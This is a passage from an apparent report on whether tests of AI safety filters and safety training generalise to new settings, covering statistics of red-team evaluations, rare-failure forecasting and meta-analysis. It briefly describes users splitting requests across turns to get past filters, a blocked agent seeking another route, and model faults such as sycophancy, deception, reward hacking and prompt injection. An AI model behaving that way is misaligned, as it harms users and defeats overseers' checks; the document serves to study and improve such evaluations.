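To apply this to a filter, let *z* be the kind of chat and *y* a harmful answer. Suppose the filter removes 80% of harmful answers in single-turn chats and 30% in multi-turn chats. Without it, 1% of answers in single-turn chats and 7% of those in multi-turn chats are harmful. The source has few multi-turn chats, but they supply a quarter of the answers in the target. Out of 64,000 answers in each setting:

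| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in single-turn chats | 63,000 | 48,000 |
| Answers in multi-turn chats | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| Harmful answers in single-turn chats | 630 | 480 |
| Harmful answers in multi-turn chats | 70 | 1,120 |
| Share of harm from single-turn chats | 90% | 30% |
| Harmful answers the filter removes | 504 + 21 = 525 | 384 + 336 = 720 |
| Relative reduction | 75% | 45% |

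With the filter on, the formula gives a harm rate in the target of 0.2% × 0.75 + 4.9% × 0.25 = 1.375%. With the filter off, it gives 1% × 0.75 + 7% × 0.25 = 2.5%, so the reduction is 45%. A shortcut is to weight the two removal rates by each kind of chat's share of the harm, which gives 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30% = 45%. Weighting by shares of answers instead is an easy mistake and would give 67.5%. The filter also removes more harmful answers in the target than in the source, though a smaller share of them.

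The calculation assumes that, for each kind of chat, the rate of harm with the filter is the same in both settings, and so is the rate without it. Every kind of chat in the target must also have occurred in the source test, the company must know the target's mix of chats, and turning on the filter must not change that mix. This last assumption is doubtful, because people rephrase requests that a filter blocks, which turns single-turn chats into multi-turn ones. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the formula is wrong when the treatment affects *z*, which here is the kind of chat. The weights should then come from the mix of chats with the filter on, which can't be measured from conversations recorded without it.

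A company that measures the shares of harm directly in the target can drop the assumption about baseline rates and needs only the 80% and the 30% to carry over. But to measure those shares, it has to find harmful answers in the target, and it can then run the filter on those answers. Measuring the shares therefore saves work mainly when the company has counts but not the text, for example from incident reports that record only the kind of chat.

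Pearl and Bareinboim write down their assumptions in a "selection diagram". Arrows run from causes to effects, and an extra marker points to each variable that might arise differently in the two settings. For the filter, a marker would point to the kind of chat. Harm would have no marker, on the assumption that, given the kind of chat and the filter, it arises in the same way in both settings. Someone with a complete diagram can use algebra to work out, before collecting any data, whether the target effect follows from the source experiment and observations in the target. If markers point to every variable, the source experiment is no use for the target.

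### A kind of use that nobody tested

The formula gives only a range if the target includes a use that the source test left out. Suppose single-turn chats produce 30% of the harm in the target, multi-turn chats another 30%, and a coding agent (a model that carries out programming tasks by itself) the remaining 40%. The chats contribute 0.3 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 33 percentage points to the overall reduction. Nobody has tested the filter on the agent, so the agent could contribute anything from 0 points, if the filter misses all the harm there, to 40 points, if it catches everything. The overall reduction is therefore between 33% and 73%, assuming the filter never adds harm.

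The width of this range equals the untested share of the harm, so more testing on chats won't narrow it. The range is not a margin of error around a best guess, because the data give no reason to think the true value is nearer the middle than the ends. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes a similar point about programs that learn from one kind of data and then classify another. Where the two kinds don't overlap, the observed data cannot distinguish complete failure from complete success without further assumptions.

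Even the 33% reduction isn't guaranteed if the filter can add harm. A blocked agent might look for another way to finish its task and do more damage. If that doubled the harm from the agent, total harm would rise by 7% (40 − 33 = 7).

A range can still be enough to make a decision. An operator that needs at least a 30% reduction can go ahead, one that needs 80% can't, and one that needs 50% has to test the filter on the agent. Reasoning can also narrow the range. If there are good grounds for thinking that the filter works at least as well on the agent as in multi-turn chats, the range becomes 45% to 73%. The 12-point rise in the lower bound is only as reliable as that judgement.

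### A bound on a filter's errors

A filter is a classifier: it sorts inputs into harmful and harmless. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how often a classifier can be wrong when the inputs change. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the sample of inputs grows, the limit is

ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½*d*(S, T) + λ.

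Here *h* is the filter, and ε_S(*h*) and ε_T(*h*) are its error rates in the source and the target. The distance *d*(S, T) depends on the set of classifiers from which the developer chose *h*. Any two classifiers in that set have one disagreement rate on source inputs and another on target inputs, and half of *d* is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single classifier in the set achieves.

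The proof compares *h* with *h*\*, the classifier with the lowest combined error in the source and target. Whenever *h* is wrong in the target, either *h*\* is wrong too or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the target is at most ½*d* higher than in the source. In the source, they can disagree only when one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of *h* is therefore at most its source error, plus ½*d*, plus λ, which is the sum of the source and target errors of *h*\*.

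A company can measure the source error on examples that someone has labelled harmful or harmless. It can estimate the distance without labels, by training a program to tell source text from target text and measuring how well it does. To estimate λ, though, it needs to know how often *h*\* is wrong in the target, and that depends on which target inputs are harmful. Estimating λ therefore runs into Steel's circle. As Ben-David and colleagues note, anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate this accurately would not need to adapt a classifier from the source. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes later work that offers a consistent estimate of λ (one that approaches the true value as the data grow), but this also requires some target labels.

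λ can be large even when source and target text look the same. Suppose 10% of the messages on two services give exact doses of a strong painkiller. The messages are harmless on a service for nurses and harmful on one for teenagers, and otherwise the text is identical, so the distance is zero. A filter that makes no mistakes on the nurses' service lets every one of these messages through on the teenagers' service, an error rate of 10%. No classifier that sees only the text can be right in both places, so λ is also 10%, and nothing in the unlabelled text would reveal it. Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a counterexample of this sort for methods that make source and target data look alike to a classifier. Such methods can succeed, and keep the source error small, while errors in the target are large.

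Ben-David and colleagues trained programs to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and other goods, then tested them on reviews of clothing. Programs made more errors when the measured distance between their training reviews and the clothing reviews was greater. The researchers treated λ as negligible, which is reasonable for reviews because most words of praise mean much the same for any product. That assumption is harder to justify for judging whether an answer is harmful, which depends more on who is reading. The bound was also too loose to give a useful estimate of the error rate. For books and DVDs, the distance term alone was well above one half, which is the error rate of random guessing.

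When harmful answers are rare, a filter can meet even a tight bound on its error rate without blocking any of them, because the bound limits errors as a share of all inputs. On the timetable assistant, 0.02% of answers are harmful, so a filter that blocks nothing has an error rate of 0.02%.

### When the relevant differences are unknown

Pearl and Bareinboim's method starts from a list of the ways two settings might differ, and critics doubt that anyone has such a list. Khosrowi makes this objection to economists who adjust trial results for the make-up of a new population, much as the transport formula does. The adjustment accounts for differences in how common a characteristic is, but not for differences in its effect. For example, extra lessons may help pupils keep up in one school system but worsen their results in another, where classmates look down on them for needing help. Adjusting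 for the number of pupils with extra lessons would then make the prediction worse. Checking whether the lessons work the same way in both places brings back the circle, because it requires knowledge of the new place that the trial result was meant to supply.

Pearl and Bareinboim describe a related failure. Suppose researchers did not record age in Los Angeles and New York and used language skill in its place. If New Yorkers with a given level of skill tend to be older than Angelenos with the same level, the treatment's effect at each level will differ between the cities. The data on treatment, outcome and skill fit this situation as well as one in which the formula works, so the researchers can't tell from them which formula to use.

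The number of turns in a chat could easily be a stand-in of this kind. Suppose that in multi-turn chats the filter catches 40% of the harmful answers that people get by accident and none of those they get by deliberately splitting up a request. If three quarters of the harmful answers in the source's multi-turn chats are accidental, the filter removes 30% of them, as in the example above. If only a quarter are accidental in the target's, it removes 10%. The overall reduction in the target is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31%, but a company that had recorded only the number of turns would have predicted 45%.

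Pearl and Bareinboim concede that their diagrams require more knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram, but they argue that no transfer is justified without it. This seems logically right, since a company that expects its 75% to hold everywhere is also making an assumption, though an unwritten one, about how often people split up requests. Khosrowi questions whether anyone can support such assumptions, and on that point his argument is stronger. He wants researchers to back the adjustments with interviews, local experts and other qualitative evidence, rather than abandon them. In Bangladesh, according to an evaluator Cartwright quotes, the importance of mothers-in-law was discovered by reading anthropology.

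The formula may be most useful when its prediction is wrong. If a company predicts 45% but finds about 31% in a modest sample from the target, it learns that something other than chat length matters and can look for it. But without a sample from the target, the company can't use the formula to detect a difference that nobody has thought of.

### Studies that were never meant to generalise

Some researchers argue that not every study needs to generalise. The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in 1983 that critics often fault laboratory experiments for failing to generalise when the experimenters never meant them to. Many experiments test what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory. An artificial result can still be interesting because it shows what can happen, even if it rarely does.

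Research on how safeguards fail often looks for a counterexample to a general claim. For example, testers who try to restore a capability after unlearning don't need a representative sample of attackers or a realistic setting, because a single success refutes the claim that the capability was gone.

Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, supports Mook but worries that he concedes too much, because a test may need an artificial setting. For example, one can test whether rain made a road wet by climbing a tall tree and feeling the top leaves. The leaves make a good test because they are so unlike the road. Someone who washed the road might also have washed nearby streets, but is unlikely to have washed the treetops. Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1982), in *The Concept of External Validity*, had also argued against trying to maximise external validity in any single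 study that tests a theory.

Berkowitz and Donnerstein (1982), in *External validity is more than skin deep*, argue that whether a laboratory result generalises is an empirical question, and that the answer depends more on the meaning participants give to the situation than on how lifelike it looks. Mitchell (2012) lists Mook's argument among the standard replies to doubts about laboratory findings, along with running field studies to see whether the effect holds outside the laboratory. A theory that has passed only laboratory tests may describe something that the laboratory creates.

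Mook's defence doesn't cover most tests of mitigations. Chow, following Mook, contrasts theory-testing with an "agricultural model" of experiments, in which researchers test a fertiliser because farmers may later use it. It then matters a great deal whether the farmers' soil is like the soil in the trial. A developer likewise tests a filter because it plans to deploy that filter, so it can't answer doubts about other settings by saying that the test was never meant to generalise.

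Still, theory-testing studies can provide some of the knowledge of mechanisms that Cartwright asks for. If an experiment shows that a filter misses requests split over several messages, an operator whose service has long chats has reason to distrust results from single-message tests, even if the experiment's chats were contrived.

Mook adds that an artificial setting may even strengthen a generalisation. If a filter holds up against testers who know exactly how it works, that is better evidence that it will hold up against ordinary users than a test in which nobody tried hard to get past it. The inference assumes that ordinary users pose the same kind of threat as the testers, only weaker. It would fail for a teenager who never tries to get past the filter but whose conversations slowly become dangerous over months.

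## How many tests, and in how many settings, are enough?

A company that tests its filter on 10,000 English chats has 10,000 trials but only one setting. It can usually add trials easily by running more prompts overnight, but adding a setting may require another language, customer or product. This makes it tempting to add trials even when the evidence covers too few settings.

### The rule of three

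Suppose the company runs *n* independent test conversations with the filter on, and none of them produces a harmful answer. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 300 trials and no failures, the bound is 1%. A bound of 1 in 200,000 needs about 600,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in that many trials would raise the bound by more than half, to about 4.7/*n*.

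Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital that runs short of beds with heart monitors and moves low-risk patients to ordinary beds. After six months and 100 patients, none has had a cardiac arrest, but by the rule of three the risk could still be as high as 3%.

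Treating the upper bound as a best guess can lead to bad decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution may backfire in later calculations. For example, suppose a company knows that its old filter lets harm through in 0.8% of conversations, and a new filter has let none through in 300. If the company compares 0.8% with the new filter's upper bound of 1%, it will keep the old one. But even if it had started by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which is very pessimistic, the 300 results would give about a 91% chance that the new filter is better.

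The paper recommends starting from what one already knows about the likely rate (a "prior") and using the whole range of probabilities that results. The choice of prior therefore matters. After 300 clean trials, the prior used above gives an expected rate of 0.33%, while another standard prior, also meant to be neutral, gives 0.17%.

A clean test also has no baseline, so it can't show that the filter reduced harm. Testing with and without the filter takes many more trials. If the filter halves a harm rate of 1%, the company needs about 3,700 prompts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided 5% test (Kaur, 2026, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*). With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, the chance is 23%.

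### Near-duplicate prompts

The rule of three assumes the trials are independent. Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a commercial security company, points out that test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse a close paraphrase too, so the paraphrase adds little information.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family of paraphrases and ρ is the correlation between the results of two prompts in the same family. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. For example, a test with 12 requests in 25 wordings each has 300 prompts, but its effective sample size is 300/(1 + 24ρ).

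| Correlation within a family | Effective number of prompts | 95% upper bound after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 88 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 12 | 22% |

In the last row, the company has effectively tested 12 prompts. The middle row is approximate, and Kaur recommends modelling the dependence directly when it matters.

Sampling several answers to each prompt causes a similar problem. In its published description of Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts had produced an answer worse than a fixed refusal. It sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were bad. Kaur notes that these figures can be used to estimate the share of prompts that can produce a bad answer, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Without a count of bad answers, readers can't calculate the share of answers that were bad, which matters more to users.

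### How much a clean result should change a belief

A company may want to know whether a clean result favours one rate of harm over another. Suppose it is deciding between a higher rate *p*₁, which it would consider unsafe, and a lower rate *p*₀, which it would accept. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of that result at the higher rate divided by its chance at the lower rate:

[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ.

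Kaur compares an unsafe rate of 0.1% with a rate of 0.05% and finds that 520 clean prompts give a likelihood ratio of (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰ = 0.77. Multiplying the earlier odds of the unsafe rate by this ratio gives the new odds, so someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would now put the chance of the unsafe one at 44% instead of 50%. At 1% against 0.5%, 458 clean prompts give (0.99/0.995)⁴⁵⁸ ≈ 0.10, which lowers the same person's estimate from 50% to 9%. The rates differ by a factor of two in both comparisons, but a long run of clean prompts is much less likely when harm is common.

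For the same reason, one failure can be reassuring. In 520 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harmful answers on average, and one with a 0.5% rate about 2.6. Exactly one harmful answer is therefore nearly seven times as likely at the lower rate. At rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the test would more likely than not produce no harmful answers, and exactly one is about 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate.

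The change in odds the company needs depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. Kaur considers a regulator who judges the first error 100 times as bad as the second and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator should approve the release only if the evidence cuts those odds by a factor of 100. If the acceptable rate is half the unsafe rate, this takes 915 prompts without an unsafe response for an unsafe rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1%, and 92,097 for 0.01%.

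Kaur concludes that fixed lists of prompts work for common harms but can't certify that very rare ones are absent. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't even halve the odds of an unsafe rate below about 1 in 70,000. A firm that sells security testing benefits from the claim that public benchmarks fall short, but the algebra is easy to check and correct. The harm rates are assumed, though, and nobody has good estimates for the worst harms.

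One way around the limit is a better test. Suppose a skilled attacker's campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, since (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) = 1/9. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to match this if each prompt had a 0.1% chance of breaking an unsafe model and a 0.05% chance of breaking an acceptable one. These success rates are invented, though, and a tester would have to measure the real ones on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable. A campaign in which each attempt builds on the last also counts as only one trial, however many prompts it uses.

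### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Developers can also extrapolate from prompts that nearly fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, uses the fact that a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that the model refuses in testing may still have a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer. The researchers call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. For a fixed harmful sentence, they can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the model to write the sentence.

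Much of the risk often comes from a few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. To forecast how bad the worst prompt will be in a larger sample, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*),

which rises as *p* rises. They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls along a straight line:

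ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, with *a* negative.

The worst score among *n* prompts is roughly the score that a fraction 1/*n* of all prompts would exceed. Setting *S* = 1/*n* gives a worst score of ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, which rises by the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The probability has risen from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the size of the exponent has shrunk by a factor of 1.5. Under the straight-line assumption, it shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

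| Number of prompts | Chance of a harmful answer from the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no harm at all.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and the line follows from one of them, the Gumbel. If the real tail has another shape, or if the ten highest scores aren't far enough into the tail, the forecast will be wrong, and the error will probably grow the further the forecast extends.

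Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts per substance. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

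The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average error in absolute terms was under two percentage points, but tiny probabilities matter when a model answers billions of prompts. Most of the tests also tracked one exact sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many ways. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers instead. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would produce harm more than half the time.

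Jones and colleagues extrapolated at most a thousandfold, and they drew both sets of prompts from the same source. They did not test what happens when users or attackers change what they ask. They suggest building test sets from past usage, which seems reasonable for ordinary users but less so for attackers, who adapt to the model.

Later work has improved parts of the method without removing this limit. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one prompt in ten gets partway to a failure, one in ten of those gets further, and so on for six stages, the failure has a one in a million chance. At each stage, though, a tester never has to find anything rarer than one in ten. The paper also proposes a way of scoring estimates that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates, because an underestimate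 may hide a danger, while an overestimate may only waste auditors' time.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory to forecast the worst unseen query. Its data set has 7,725 queries (309 requests with 25 paraphrases each), and the set it forecasts is only a little over twice the size of the set it learns from. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the model so that forecasts of its worst failures become more accurate, which is useful even if the failures don't become rarer.

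*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) explains why searching for failures isn't enough. A search shows where a model fails, but a probability of failure is meaningful only for a stated distribution of prompts. A forecast for English chats therefore applies only to English chats, however many it covers.

### Variation between settings

Kaur likewise argues that a clean test puts no upper limit on harm in use without some assumption linking the test prompts to those in use. One such assumption is that the settings a company has tested come from the same population as the one it hasn't. Medical researchers make this assumption when they combine trials from different hospitals or countries in a random-effects meta-analysis.

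In this model, the measured effect in setting *i* is

*y*ᵢ = μ + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ.

Here μ is the average effect over all settings in the population, *u*ᵢ is the difference between the true effect in setting *i* and that average, and *e*ᵢ is the error from testing a limited number of cases. The variance of the *u*ᵢ, τ², measures how much the true effect varies between settings. Testing more cases in each setting reduces *e*ᵢ but doesn't change τ².

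Suppose the percentage of harmful answers that a filter removes varies between settings with a standard deviation of 22 points. Testing the filter on 100 harmful answers in one setting gives a sampling error of about 5 points, and testing it on 10,000 reduces this to half a point. But the extra 9,900 answers barely improve a prediction for another setting, because most of the uncertainty comes from the variation between settings.

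For the same reason, spreading a fixed number of trials over more settings usually helps. With 1,000 harmful answers, a company could test 200 in each of 5 settings or 50 in each of 20. The standard error of the average effect would be about 10 points with 5 settings and about 5 points with 20.

### Predicting a sixth setting

Suppose a company tests its filter in five settings, with each test large enough that its sampling error is negligible, and finds that the filter removes 80%, 70%, 60%, 40% and 25% of the harm. The mean reduction is 55%, and the standard deviation between settings is 22.4 points. The standard error of the mean is 22.4/√5 = 10 points. With only five settings, a 95% interval for the mean extends 2.78 standard errors either way, from about 27% to 83%.

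This interval is for the average over all settings. A bank that is about to become the sixth setting wants a prediction interval, which allows for its own difference from the average. Guddat, Grouven and colleagues (2012), in *A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses*, describe it as the region expected to contain about 95% of the true effects. The calculation adds the variance between settings to the variance of the mean:

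55 ± 2.78 × √(22.4² + 10²) = 55 ± 68.

The interval runs from −13%, which would mean the filter increases harm, to 123%, which is impossible because no filter can remove more than all the harm. The calculation is still of some use to the bank, because on the same assumptions the filter has about a 96% chance of reducing harm in the sixth setting and about an 82% chance of reducing it by at least 30%.

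The formula in *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* uses a multiplier larger than 2.78 to roughly account for analysts also having to estimate τ² from noisy results. This would widen the interval to between −23% and 133%.

Analysts usually work with the logarithm of the risk ratio to avoid estimating reductions above 100%. The risk ratio is the rate of harm with the mitigation divided by the rate without it, so an 80% reduction is a risk ratio of 0.2. Converting back from the logarithm always gives a ratio above zero, which means a reduction below 100%. If the filter can remove harmful answers but never add them, the log odds that it catches a harmful answer may be a better choice, because they keep the reduction between 0 and 100%.

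| Scale of calculation | Average reduction (95% interval) | 95% interval for a sixth setting |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage reduction | 55% (27% to 83%) | −13% to 123% |
| Log risk ratio | 60% (22% to 79%) | −102% to 92% |
| Log odds of catching harm | 56% (27% to 81%) | 6% to 96% |

The choice of scale hardly affects the average, but it changes the lower end of the prediction from a slight benefit to a doubling of harm. Five results are too few to show which scale is right, so the analyst has to choose one based on what the filter can and can't do.

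### The number of settings

Testing more settings narrows the prediction interval quickly at first and then hardly at all. If the standard deviation between settings stays at 22.4 points, its margins on the percentage scale are as follows.

| Settings tested | Margin for the average | Margin for one new setting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±56 points | ±111 points |
| 5 | ±28 | ±68 |
| 10 | ±16 | ±53 |
| 20 | ±10 | ±48 |
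| 100 | ±4 | ±45 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±44 |

Testing the filter in ten settings instead of three halves the uncertainty about how it will do in a new one. After about 20, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from real differences between settings, so the company would do better to find out what causes them. If the filter does worse in long chats, for example, knowing how long the bank's chats are will narrow the prediction more than testing in another 80 settings.

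A simpler calculation doesn't assume that effects follow a bell curve. If the tested settings and the new one are random draws from the same population, each is equally likely to have the worst result. After five settings, there is a one-in-six chance that the next will be worse than any so far. To reduce that chance to one in 20, the company needs to test 19 settings.

The rule of three also applies to settings. If a mitigation meets its target in all of 60 randomly chosen settings, the 95% upper bound on the share of settings where it fails is about 5%. The company must also run enough trials in each setting to know whether the mitigation met its target there. Bounding the harm rate at 1% in one setting takes 300 trials without harm. To be 95% confident that the harm rate is below 1% in all of 20 settings, the company needs about 600 such trials in each, or 12,000 in total. If the target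 were 1 in 200,000 instead of 1%, the total would be 24 million.

### How much effects vary in practice

Economists and psychologists have often repeated the same intervention in many places, so they can check predictions of this kind. Schorfheide and You (2025), in *Uncertainty in Empirical Economics*, grouped similar studies, set aside one study in each group, and predicted its result from the others. They first assumed that every study in a group had the same true effect, so that results differed only through sampling error. If that were right, their 80% intervals should have contained about 80% of the set-aside results.

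For "nudges" by two US government units, such as letters encouraging people to use a service, the intervals contained only 38% to 42% of the results. For Many Labs, a project in which 36 sites repeated the same psychology experiments, the intervals contained 54% to 71%, depending on how Schorfheide and You chose and grouped the studies. When the researchers allowed the true effect to vary, the intervals contained 76% to 88% of the Many Labs results and 91% to 95% of the nudge results, so the nudge intervals became too wide.

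They also found that estimates of the variation are unreliable when they come from only a few studies. For seven trials of small loans to poor households, they divided the results into 15 groups, each with one or two studies to predict from. Dividing the same results in ten other ways gave estimates of the variance between studies (τ²) from 0 to about 490, and the share of results inside the 80% intervals ranged from 53% to 100%. A company with three test settings would have the same trouble estimating τ². *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026) adds that even a method with the right coverage on average should be interpreted cautiously.

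The best-studied precedent is the economist Eva Vivalt's work on development programmes. AidGrade, the non-profit she founded, collected 635 evaluations of 20 types of programme, including bed nets, school meals and small loans. Collins summarises the published results in *Generalisability*. Someone who used one study to predict whether a similar programme would help or harm elsewhere would be right 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A simple prediction of the effect's size would typically be wrong by about 249%.

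*How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt, 2019) gives details from an earlier version, in which predictions of the direction were right 67% of the time. Sampling error accounted for only 9% of the variation in results, so larger studies of the same programmes would not have made the results much more alike. Predictions of the direction were right at least 90% of the time for the effects of bed nets on malaria, cash payments on school enrolment, and text-message reminders on attendance, but they were only slightly better than guessing for most outcomes of small loans and financial education.

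This is partly because the direction of a small effect is easy to get wrong. Predictions of direction were right about 98% of the time when the average effect was large and varied little, compared with 53% when it was small and varied a lot. The 61% is therefore a poor guide to any particular programme, and it would be a worse guide to AI filters, whose effects may vary more or less than those of development programmes.

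A company with results from only one setting might try to use the variation within that setting to estimate the variation between settings. In a blog post, Vivalt reports a correlation of 0.54 between the two kinds of variation when she averaged the studies of each programme and outcome. The relationship was much noisier for single studies.

Knowing more about each study helped, though it is unclear how much. Vivalt called the improvement modest in the earlier version, but wrote in the published article (Vivalt, 2020) that study characteristics can reduce the variation "appreciably". For deworming's effect on children's weight, one characteristic explained about two thirds of the variance between studies. But there were only nine studies, and that characteristic was the best-fitting of several, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

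Vivalt also found that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after allowing for the size of the study. The prediction interval assumes that the new setting comes from the same population as the tested ones. If academics run the trials and a government then takes over the programme, that assumption is false, and the interval will be centred on too large an effect. Classical statistics assumes that samples are drawn from a defined population by a known process, which social scientists rarely have, according to a discussion of aggregating evidence on the development economics site VoxDev.

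AI developers rarely test in a random sample of settings either. They test where they have staff, data and willing customers, and those customers are probably the most able to set the filter up properly and respond to its alerts. Twenty such settings may give similar results and a narrow interval, but that interval would still be a poor prediction of how well the filter would work in a small clinic with no technical staff. Attackers make the assumption of random sampling even less plausible, because they look for the setting where the mitigation is weakest.

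Selective publication can also bias the average. Collins quotes a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos, in which nudges in academic journals raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in trials by the two US nudge units. They attribute about 70% of the gap to journals' preference for striking results, an effect that small trials made worse. If researchers publish tests of AI mitigations mainly when the mitigation works, combining more of those tests will make the estimated average more precise but leave it too high.

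## How well does safety training carry over to new tasks, languages and models?

In safety training, the developer chooses the examples but not what the model learns from them. For example, a model trained to refuse questions about poisoning people may have learned not to help anyone hurt others, or it may have learned to refuse any question that mentions poison. It would do well on the training examples either way, so the developer has to test it on other requests. Good results on tests that differ more from the training are stronger evidence that the model learned what the developer intended.

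### New prompts

The usual precaution is a held-out test, which uses tasks, data or models that played no part in developing the mitigation. A randomly chosen tenth of the prompts, set aside for testing, meets this definition, but if the prompts come in groups of 20 paraphrases, the training set will contain paraphrases of almost every test prompt.

In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) held out whole categories of prompts instead. A3 is a program that repairs a fault in a model with little human help. Given one example of the bad behaviour, the program works out categories of prompt that might provoke that behaviour, then writes 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts for each. About a tenth of the categories, usually ones unlike the rest, are left out of training and used in the final test.

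One of the faults was sycophancy, here the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user disputes it. After training, the open model Qwen-2.5-7B did this on 5.3% of the prompts in the held-out categories. On a sycophancy test written by other researchers, its failure rate fell only from 68% to 42%. The outside test may be harder. The held-out categories may also have resembled the training categories more than the outside prompts did, because A3 generated both sets of categories.

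Held-out prompts can be easier than prompts from the training categories. Zhang and colleagues trained one model to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) using a simpler method that didn't use A3's categories. The model failed on 19% of A3's validation prompts, which came from the same categories as A3's training data, but on only 12.7% of the held-out prompts.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a larger experiment, part of Anthropic's fellows programme, that used public benchmarks. Copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked as automated researchers and tried to fix ten faults in small open models. The faults included sycophancy, deception and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is reading. Each copy proposed a training method, trained the model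 for about 30 minutes, saw the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

For each fault, the automated researchers tried to improve three to five benchmark scores at once. On each benchmark, the measure of success was

(score − baseline)/(1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the original model's score and 1 is a perfect score. If the score is the share of safe answers, this equals the relative reduction in unsafe ones. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them fails to improve. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 0. The best methods scored between 26%, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task), as Chen and colleagues report.

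For each fault, they kept one more benchmark hidden from the automated researchers. Some of these differed much more than others from the benchmarks used for optimisation. The hidden test for power seeking used new games from the same collection of text adventures. The one for hallucination used a different dataset, and the one for prompt injection also changed the format, to tasks in which the model uses tools. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. If the methods had made no difference, the chance of improvement on all ten would have been about 1 in 1,000. The result is therefore good evidence that the methods helped, but it doesn't show by how much.

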